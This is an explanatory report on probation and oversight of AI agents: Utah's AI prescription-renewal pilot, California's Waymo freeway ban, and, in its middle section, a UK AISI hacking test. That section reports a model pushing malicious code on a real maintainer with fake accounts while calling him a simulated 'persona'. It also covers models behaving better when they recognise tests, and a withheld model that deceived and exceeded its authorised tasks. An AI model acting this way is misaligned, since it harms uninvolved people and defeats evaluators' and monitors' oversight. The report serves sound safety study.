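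But physicians also disagree with each other. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, present it as good news that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's agent as often as they agreed with each other. If that rate was about 91%, an excellent human doctor reviewed the same way would also have scored about 91% and failed a 98% test. Legion's pass mark makes sense only if psychiatric renewals are so routine that competent physicians almost never disagree about them, or if the count leaves out disagreements that a second physician resolves in the agent's favor.

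An agent can also raise its score by taking fewer risks. If it approves only the easiest cases and escalates the rest, physicians will agree with nearly all its approvals, but it will save them little work. Escalating fewer cases saves more work but approves more people who should have seen a doctor. A single agreement rate counts a wrong approval, which can injure a patient, the same as a needless escalation, which usually takes some of her time. Doctronic's monthly reports must give separate agreement rates for approvals and denials, which is more informative than one combined rate.

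The state has tried to account for how serious each disagreement is. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had graded each disagreement on a published scale of medical risk, and that none rated above "minor-to-moderate". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

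A harder problem arises when the agent and its reviewer make the same mistake. The office's memorandum lists information that a full medical record may contain but a pharmacy record does not: kidney and liver tests, blood pressure over time, new diagnoses, reactions to a single dose, and notes from a hospital stay. For example, a hospital doctor may have told a patient to stop taking a drug whose prescription is still active at the pharmacy. If the patient doesn't mention this, the agent and a physician who sees only what the agent gathered will both approve the renewal, and the case will count as an agreement.

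Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues argued in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026 that nothing the state or company had made public showed that the system had access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quoted them as writing, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They also argued that responsibility had become hard to trace. When a doctor renews a drug wrongly, the patient can complain about a named person with a license and an insurer, but responsibility for the system's renewals is spread over the developer, a contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. They reported that those terms still capped damages and required individual arbitration, though they may have read the terms before the state's changes took effect.

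*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, March 2026) is milder. It calls the pilot a measured step with meaningful safeguards, including the review of the first 250 patients. It also notes that the pilot addresses problems such as the shortage of doctors and the cost of seeing one. The review is a real safeguard, but the missing records limit it, because a physician can only correct a mistake that the available information reveals.

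Following patients after their renewals would test the agent better than asking whether a second reader agrees with it. The signed agreement requires Doctronic to report any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who bleeds internally will probably go to an emergency room rather than Doctronic's website, so the company may never learn of the bleeding. An absence of reported injuries is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially with fewer than 600 renewals.

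### The medical board's call for suspension

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, a panel of physicians and physician assistants that advises the state, learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision in which someone should check the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this check may stay on an outdated treatment for years. They also objected that nobody had consulted them.

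The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They mainly argued that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and suggested that members should have agreed on the letter in a public meeting.

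The main argument was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it did not address the board's objection to letting an agent renew prescriptions alone. Phase one is meant to decide whether to end the review that the state was relying on. The state's thinking has since moved toward the board's. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft law that the AI office posted on November 24 defines meaningful review as a licensed clinician judging the particular output for the particular patient before it takes effect. Checking a sample or checking afterward would not count, so phases two and three would involve no meaningful review under the draft. The draft would still allow systems without such review, but only under special agreements like Doctronic's, which could not waive malpractice liability.

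However, the board may have overestimated how closely doctors review ordinary renewals. According to the office's memorandum, a covering doctor in many clinics works through a queue of requests with little attention to each patient's recent tests. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. The memorandum also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medication as prescribed. If easier renewals prevent some of those deaths, delay also causes harm. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty in getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem.

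According to the same memorandum, these comparisons are weak because a doctor in an emergency room can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. The agent has neither advantage, and it deals with long-term illnesses, where changes over time matter most. The office still decided not to require access to medical records, since perhaps a fifth of adults in Utah have no regular doctor and a requirement might shut them out. It recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and that it record the reason when they refuse.

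The board did not get its suspension, but the state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that board members had criticized, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. The memorandum also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days. Any "yes" answer would go to a physician. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

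In October, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported three more pilots, one of which lets an AI system issue first prescriptions for acne. The office set stricter terms for such systems. Two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage, and the system needs at least 95% agreement and must catch every case that its rules require it to stop. The last condition improves on Legion's marks because it separates dangerous mistakes from differences of opinion.

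### When the agent changes during its probation

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians had judged many escalations too cautious. The state's slides, however, describe the caution as a good thing. Such tuning would change the agent's configuration during its probation, so the reviews collected so far would apply to an earlier version of the agent.

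Under the signed agreement, Doctronic may feed clinical outcomes back into the agent's training and regularly update its guidelines and safety limits. No clause restarts the count of cases after an update. The director of the AI office has to approve amendments to the proposal in writing, but an update that stays within the proposal may not need an amendment. The office could still refuse to let a group advance if it thought too many of the 250 cases came from an old version of the agent.

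Suppose that physicians have reviewed 200 renewals of blood pressure drugs when Doctronic relaxes the rules for escalation, and that they then approve all 50 renewals that follow. Only the last 50 of these 250 cases test the new version, which is the one that will work unsupervised, and 50 good cases alone are compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. The agent had escalated 28 requests in 100, and physicians thought about 19 of those deserved it. The predictable risk of relaxing the rules to stop the other nine escalations is that some of the 19 will stop as well.

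An employer would not restart a trainee's probation each time she learned something, because learning is part of the purpose. Retraining a model to be less timid about one drug can suddenly make it careless about another, which rarely happens with a trainee, and this is a reason to treat agents more strictly. But restarting after every small change would be a mistake. With nine groups at 67 renewals a month, the company would either never finish or leave known faults in place to avoid losing its progress.

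A sensible rule would depend on the type of change. Removing a drug from the list cannot make the remaining renewals worse, so it should not restart the count. A new model, or any change that lets the agent approve cases it used to escalate, should restart the count for the groups it affects. For changes in between, Doctronic could run the new version on old cases, since the agreement requires it to log every decision, and have physicians examine only those where the answer changed. Employers of human trainees have no such option. This would test the new version's decisions but not its interviews, because it may ask questions that the old patients were never asked.

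In Utah's newer pilots for acne and physical therapy, the company must report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full review by physicians. An update does not trigger that return. Doctronic's signed agreement has no automatic return to full review, although the office can impose new safeguards or end the pilot. The draft law of November 24 would require hospitals to record which version of each AI tool they are running. Without that information, nobody could tell which version each review covered.

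## Conduct in tests and conduct at work: a UK security test and a withheld OpenAI model

Utah's staged review assumes that if an agent renews prescriptions well while physicians check every case, it will still do so when they check only a few. That assumption can fail with human workers, who know when they are on probation and may behave better until it ends.

### Absences at an Italian bank

*The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* (Ichino and Riphahn, 2005) followed 545 men and 313 women whom a large Italian bank hired for white-collar jobs between January 1993 and February 1995. The new employees had no protection against dismissal during their first 12 weeks. The study used weekly attendance records from each person's first year to compare the same people before and after protection began.

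In the working-paper version, Ichino and Riphahn (2001) reported that days of absence per week more than doubled once employees were protected, with a larger increase among men. The jump was sudden, which points to the protection itself. Absence would have risen gradually if employees had slowly been learning how much of it their colleagues tolerated, or slowly caring less about impressing a manager. Winter illness is also an unlikely explanation, because the bank hired over two years and employees reached their twelfth week at different times of year.

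The study covers one bank in the 1990s and measures only attendance. Some employees may have come to work ill during their probation, in which case part of the later absence was reasonable. Still, a manager who predicted the rest of the year from the first 12 weeks would have expected fewer than half the absences that followed.

The bank's employees knew when their trial ended, and until then they risked losing their jobs. An AI agent may have nothing comparable to lose, but it can notice signs that it is being tested, and it may behave differently because of them.

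### A security test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what new AI models can do, including whether criminals could use them for hacking. In July 2026 it ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. The agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and the safeguards against hacking were off.

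UK AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that in 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people and organizations unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these, in 43 attempts at the exercise. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

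Anthropic had already deployed Mythos 5 in June. In its reasoning, the text a model produces while working through a task, it described the people it was targeting as "personas", meaning characters planted in the exercise. If it had simply mistaken a real person for a fictional one, better information should have stopped it, so the institute replayed the incident to test this.

### Telling the model that the target was real

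On a long task, an agent's software periodically replaces its full history with a summary, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, changed what Mythos 5 knew by editing the summary from just before it submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI model simulated the websites' replies, so nothing it did left the simulation.

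The clarifications did not change what Mythos 5 did. It carried on with the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. But once about four were in place, it would usually say, when asked directly, that the attack was outside the exercise and would harm a real person. It could draw the right conclusion from the facts it had, but did not act on that conclusion while working on the task.

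Other models behaved like Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in conditions where they would say, if asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on what they are asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, all made by Anthropic.

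Plainly prohibiting the attack worked much better than giving the model the facts. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. That is still a lot for conduct this serious, and with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. But an operator would normally put such a limit in the agent's main instructions, where the agent might be more likely to follow it than in a summary of past work.

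Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It often cited signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools, though many real programmers use them. In some answers it treated the year 2026 as evidence of a simulation. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons, all of which favored the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion helped them finish a task. Their evidence for this is indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

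A supervisor who monitors such an agent by reading its reasoning may see "the target is simulated" and assume the attack is part of the exercise. Anthropic has acknowledged that its own monitoring program would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

### Newer models behaved better

To find out how common the conduct was, the institute built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them between two and five times each. It counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. When a model stopped short of this, the researchers looked in its reasoning for an explanation.

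| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
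| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same clean record, but an employer should not trust them equally. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it judged the attack wrong or out of bounds, whereas GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked too difficult, so it might attack with better tools or an easier target. The score for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since the model ran out of room to continue in 153 of its 200 runs.

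The models Anthropic released after Mythos 5 did far better. They were also much more likely to suspect in their reasoning that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that the two organizations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test. In its own report, the institute says only that it cannot confidently credit the training.

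### What a trial proves if the agent recognizes it

Suppose an operator thinks a new agent is equally likely to be sound or to misbehave on 20% of real tasks. The agent completes 20 trial tasks without misconduct. If a bad agent cannot recognize the trial, it has about a 1% chance of doing this (0.8²⁰), so the operator can be about 99% sure that this agent is sound.

But suppose a bad agent recognizes 90% of the trial tasks and behaves well on those. It then misbehaves on only 2% of all the trial tasks and has a 67% chance of a clean result over the same 20 tasks (0.98²⁰). After a clean result, the operator can be only 60% sure that the agent is sound, up from 50% before the trial. The operator would need about 200 tasks to restore most of the lost confidence, and if the agent recognizes every trial task, no number of tasks is enough.

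Recognising that its surroundings are fake can also make an agent look worse than it is, because it may attack a website after concluding that nobody owns it. An agent that notices a test of its conduct may instead behave better than usual. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the replies it received were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such misconduct as important evidence, because models are sometimes wrong about being in a simulation. They cite OpenAI's finding that its models reasoned that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal use, where the work was real.

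A model's written reasoning may understate how much noticing a test affects it. Anthropic also looks for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity, which interpretability tools partly translate into readable form. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, collects the company's figures for the share of test transcripts in which the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, the latest of the four.

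The post mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this recognition changes conduct, or even in which direction. An operator needs that estimate most, because the 43% rate is harmless if recognition only makes a model explain itself more carefully. If recognition stops the model from cheating, nearly half of the good results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work.

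The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used tests that models could not reliably tell from real use, so this is possible, at least for the models of early 2026. But too much realism is dangerous, as the July incident shows. The institute learned what Mythos 5 would do to a real person because its exercise was connected to the real internet. It has since moved this kind of testing into simulations, which are safer but give a model more signs that it is being tested.

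Probation on real work avoids much of this problem. A patient's renewal request looks the same to Utah's agent whether a physician reviews the case that day, a month later or never, provided that nobody tells the agent which phase it is in. An operator can hide the end of probation from an agent by keeping the review schedule out of the instructions and files it reads, whereas the bank could not have hidden it from its employees. Probation on real work is suitable only where someone can catch a mistake before it does damage, so nobody would test for hacking this way.

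### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

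OpenAI's decision to withhold the model was like refusing an employee a promotion. US federal agencies rarely did the equivalent with human probationers, whose appointments became final by default. A model stays unreleased if nobody acts, and it has no colleagues to take its side. Withholding a model still has a downside for the developer. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

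The failure is better evidence of how the model would behave at work than a pass would have been. If models tend to behave better when they recognize a test, one that deceives its examiners anyway will probably deceive people at work too. The main doubt is whether this model misbehaved because it had noticed that its surroundings were fake.

OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model met it, and outside test results did not always lead it to withhold a model. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the institute's tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The model attempted unauthorized attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models, and OpenAI then released it. Withholding one model and releasing the other may be consistent, because the institute had turned off the filters meant to block such attacks.

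A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. The television agent that offered airtime without approval ran on this model. Its offer was far less serious than an attack on a stranger's software, but it showed the same fault reported in GPT-6.1 Astra, exceeding what it was authorized to do, and OpenAI had considered the newer model fit for release.

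The version number does not show whether OpenAI corrected the shelved model or started from a different one. The difference affects how much the release proves, because if a developer retrains a model until it passes the tests it failed, the pass is weaker evidence than the original failure.

### Dismissal and retraining

The bank's employees came to work more often while the bank could easily dismiss them. It is unclear what an operator could threaten an agent with. If the operator shuts down one deployment, other copies of the same model keep running elsewhere and don't learn of it. Arbel and colleagues think penalties could still deter an agent, while Kolt doubts that incentives suit agents at all.

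The replays do not settle this because Mythos 5 was not threatened with anything in them. A direct order usually changed its conduct, but telling it about harm to somebody else did not. The newer models are some evidence for the other side. If they do behave better when they suspect a test, they respond to observation somewhat as the bank's employees did, whether or not they have anything like a fear of dismissal.

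Telling an agent that it is always being tested could backfire if the agent concluded that its actions had no real consequences. In separate incidents, Anthropic found that Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's written principles for Claude, quoted in the LessWrong post, offer a safer approach. Claude may say that it suspects a test, but should behave as though the consequences may be real.

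Retraining is the closest thing a developer has to discipline. A reprimand affects one employee, who may resent or forget it, while retraining changes every later copy of the model. Retraining can also correct a fault without relying on fear.

The simulated exercises give some evidence that it works. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. If Mythos 5.1 had kept its predecessor's habits and merely behaved well whenever it recognized a test, it would have had to recognize about 99.5% of the runs as tests. In Anthropic's internal readings, recognizing a test influenced a choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts. Those transcripts came from different tests, and the readings may miss some recognition, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Mythos 5.1 really is better behaved.

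The replays of the July incident are less encouraging. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 frequently continued the attack that Mythos 5 had begun, even though they almost never carried one through in the new exercises. The comparison is inexact because the replays counted preparing an attack as well as attempting one. The newer models may have learned not to start an attack without learning to abandon one already under way. Alternatively, the replays may have looked less like a test because they were based on real events. Either way, a trial made up only of fresh tasks would have missed the problem.

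The institute's interpretation of Opus 5.5's conduct supports the second explanation. The model never attacked in the replays, and after reading its reasoning, the researchers think this was partly because it was more aware that it might be in a test. Training can produce this effect unintentionally. If a developer rewards good conduct in tests, a model that behaves well only in tests earns the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere.

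Developers can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training and by checking what models do outside tests. Anthropic, for example, searched its transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found no other case as severe as the four incidents it already knew about. This suggests that such misconduct is rare, but the reviewer was another Claude model, which might accept the same bad reasons for thinking that a target was simulated.

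## California's freeway ban on Waymo's driverless cars

On November 11, 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on other roads. Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet, develops and operates the cars. An AI agent drives them by steering, braking and accelerating. The agent had already passed the state's trials, so the ban is a scope restriction on an agent that had completed its probation and did most of its work well.

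### From a safety driver to paying passengers

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the state's human drivers and issues permits to companies that make driverless cars. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and can take over, then with nobody at the wheel. Finally, it applies for a deployment permit, which lets it charge passengers. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) announced new rules on April 28 that require 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, or 500,000 miles for heavy trucks.

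The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV approves the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accidents or injuries. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, points out that the regulations do not define this phrase. As in Utah's agreement with Doctronic, officials decide for themselves whether the agent has done well enough.

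A permit covers only the conditions the company has applied for, such as particular areas, types of road, speeds and hours. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside those conditions. The company needs the DMV's approval to add a new type of road, and normally has to complete another 25,000 test miles first. The list of changes that require an amended application does not include new driving software, although an update can change how every car behaves on roads the DMV has already approved.

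### Police notices and partial bans

Driverless cars used to be exempt from traffic tickets in California, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees one break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the company 72 hours to forward the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked it urgent because the car's driving seemed dangerous. If the company misses the deadline, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

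Officers must send the DMV a copy of a notice only if they issue it without stopping the car. After a traffic stop, the DMV relies on the company to report its own violation. The notices also carry no set penalty, as the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes, whereas a human driver pays a fine and loses her license after enough violations. The notices serve mainly as a record of the time, place and alleged violation, and the DMV can ask the company for video and the version of the software that was driving.

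The April rules also let the DMV restrict a company without suspending or revoking its permit, which had been the only options since 2018. The DMV can now reduce the size of a fleet, shorten its hours, keep it off certain roads or require a person in each car. It normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company can then request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force while it waits.

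### From the first incursions to the ban

Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The company stopped freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami while it worked on the problem. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. It updated the software, and Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported on July 29 that the cars were returning.

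About 14 weeks later, on November 5, Waymo cars again entered an active closure. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars did so on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them. A video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

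The DMV issued its order on November 11, finding that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and repairs that followed the May incidents. The order applies to both Waymo's driverless testing permit and its deployment permit, so the company cannot send even an empty driverless car onto a California freeway.

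Waymo noted that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and Potter quotes it as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The DMV's word, "recurring", fits better because Waymo had reported more than a dozen incursions by June, and three cars made the same mistake at one closure after the repair.

By the time the news became public on November 17, Waymo had also stopped freeway rides outside California while it reviewed its performance. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV has no authority in Arizona, Florida or Texas, but the fault probably affects the cars there too. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so the cars are back at the first stage of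 their probation on those roads.

Before its cars can return to freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV's rules require it to lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but do not specify how much evidence is enough. Potter reported on November 18 that the DMV had given no timeline, and by early December there was no public sign that it had lifted the ban.

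Three months without a reported incursion would be weak evidence, since the July repair seemed to work for about that long. A better measure is the number of closures the cars have handled. To be 95% confident that they enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an incursion. Waymo could simulate that many quickly, and the DMV accepts simulation as part of the evidence when a company applies to expand its permit. But engineers can only simulate layouts they have thought of or recorded. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they have no script for.

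### What the crash figures leave out

Waymo's overall safety figures are very good. Its latest analysis, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, found that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, and in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. That works out to about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, or one every 1.5 million miles, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance, or one every 263,000 miles.

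The company did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, also found that the cars crash less often than people. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles, during which the cars had 64 crashes that the researchers judged serious enough to report to the police.

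The incursions had almost no effect on these figures. An incursion that hurts nobody and hits nothing does not count as a crash, however close the car came to a worker. Driving past closures is also a small part of all driving. If one mile in 10,000 ran past an active closure, and the cars were 100 times as dangerous there as elsewhere, their overall crash rate would rise by only about 1%.

The figures may not cover freeways. Waymo's explanation of its method describes the human benchmarks as rates for surface streets, meaning roads other than freeways. If the latest analysis uses the same method, the 82% is good evidence about the roads where the cars may still drive but provides none about the freeways the DMV has closed to them.

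Test mileage has the same weakness as an average. Under the assumption above, a 50,000-mile test would include five miles beside closures, so it could reveal a system that drives badly most of the time but would probably miss a fault that appears only at certain closures. The test would also be too short to measure injury risk, because even a system twice as dangerous as human drivers would have a 68% chance of completing it without an injury crash.

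Waymo's good average safety record is still a strong reason to leave its cars on city streets. Waymo's figures suggest that if a total ban moved a million miles of that driving to average human drivers, about three more injury crashes would occur. Banning the cars only from freeways avoids most of that harm. The main drawback is longer trips for some passengers, though some of them may choose a human driver instead.

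A ban on freeways stops all the freeway incursions and leaves the street service alone. Halving the fleet instead would have halved the number of cars that met a closure, but it would also have removed half of the safe trips. The ban works because the DMV knew where the fault appeared. If the cars had made equally dangerous mistakes at unpredictable times on every kind of road, the DMV could not have drawn a boundary that excluded the dangerous driving and kept the safe driving.

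The DMV banned the cars from freeways rather than only from construction zones, which they were already supposed to avoid. A closure may appear overnight, and a car that fails to recognize it cannot obey a rule about it. Freeways stay where they are, so engineers can remove them from the map a car uses to plan its route. The restriction therefore had to be wider than the fault, so that the car could follow it without having to recognize a closure.

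California has another workaround for this problem in emergencies. Officials can send a company an electronic message marking an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The cars then depend on officials knowing where the danger is. A similar system for roadworks would help only if crews reported every closure accurately and on time.

### Why Cruise lost its permits

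In 2023 the DMV dealt much more harshly with Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. That August, Cruise's cars froze at intersections, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire truck. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it negotiated with Cruise, which agreed to halve its fleet.

On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off and dragged her 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV took away Cruise's permission to operate without human drivers after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. Cruise had allegedly shown a video of the incident but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never regained the permission, and its taxi service never returned.

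The DMV treated Waymo and Cruise differently partly because it gained the formal power to impose a partial ban only in April 2026. But it had arranged a partial measure with Cruise two months before suspending the company, and it did not settle for another one. A partial ban relies on the company's information about what went wrong and where. If a company hides the worst part of a crash, a regulator cannot be sure that the fault is confined to one situation, or that the company will report the next one.

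The current rules allow the DMV to suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information, even if no one has been hurt. Nothing in the accounts of Waymo's ban suggests that the company hid its incursions. The officer on Interstate 280 saw one of them, and Waymo's recall report described many of the earlier ones.

A similar problem could affect the police notices. After a traffic stop, only the company is required to forward the notice to the DMV, and the notices most useful to the DMV are those a company would rather not forward.

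### Restricted licenses for human drivers

Many places license young drivers in steps, an approach called graduated licensing. A learner first drives with an adult beside her, then may drive unsupervised except in riskier conditions, such as late at night or with teenage passengers, and finally gets a full license. California's permits for driverless cars follow much the same order, with a safety driver in place of the supervising adult.

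Graduated licensing reduces crashes among young drivers. Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) reviewed 34 studies of it for Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews. In the first year of the programs, crashes among 16-year-old drivers fell by a median of 15.5%, and injury crashes by 21%. These rates are per head of population, so the declines could come from 16-year-olds driving less, driving better, or both.

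The freeway ban's only effect, at least at first, is that Waymo's cars drive less. Restrictions on young drivers commonly end after a set time or at a certain age. A teenager who may not drive at night still gains experience by day and grows up, which makes her safer in the dark when the restriction ends. Waymo's cars can cover millions of miles of city streets without getting any better at handling freeway closures. They improve only if engineers find the fault and change the software, so it makes sense that the ban ends when Waymo produces evidence.

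Restrictions are easier to enforce on a driverless car than on a teenage driver. A teenager can ignore a curfew, perhaps at her friends' urging, if her parents are asleep and no police officer stops her. Waymo can remove freeways from its whole fleet's routes at once. Account permissions similarly limit what coding agents can do.

### One driver in thousands of cars

California penalizes the manufacturer because a penalty on the car, which has no money or license of its own, would achieve nothing. Impounding the three cars from Route 101 would have left the same software driving the rest of the fleet. The June recall covered nearly 4,000 cars, according to a TechCrunch report linked by KQED. Waymo can change the software in all of them, and it loses business while they stay off freeways.

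The penalty works whether or not an AI agent itself responds to incentives, because it gives a reason to behave to people who certainly have something to lose and who can correct the fault. It helps that Waymo is both developer and operator, so responsibility is less divided than it is for Utah's prescription renewals.

Shared software makes it misleading to judge each car separately. If every car had an independent 1% chance of misreading a closure, three particular cars would all misread it about one time in a million. Three cars did enter the closure on Route 101, probably because they used the same software and saw much the same arrangement of cones and signs. While one human driver's mistake is little evidence about the next driver, one incursion by a Waymo is a reason to worry about every Waymo that will pass the same spot.

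When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. The cars shared the same failure, whereas human drivers, who also cope badly with dead traffic lights, do not all stop for the same reason. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The company had too few remote supervisors to handle so many calls at once. Companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds.

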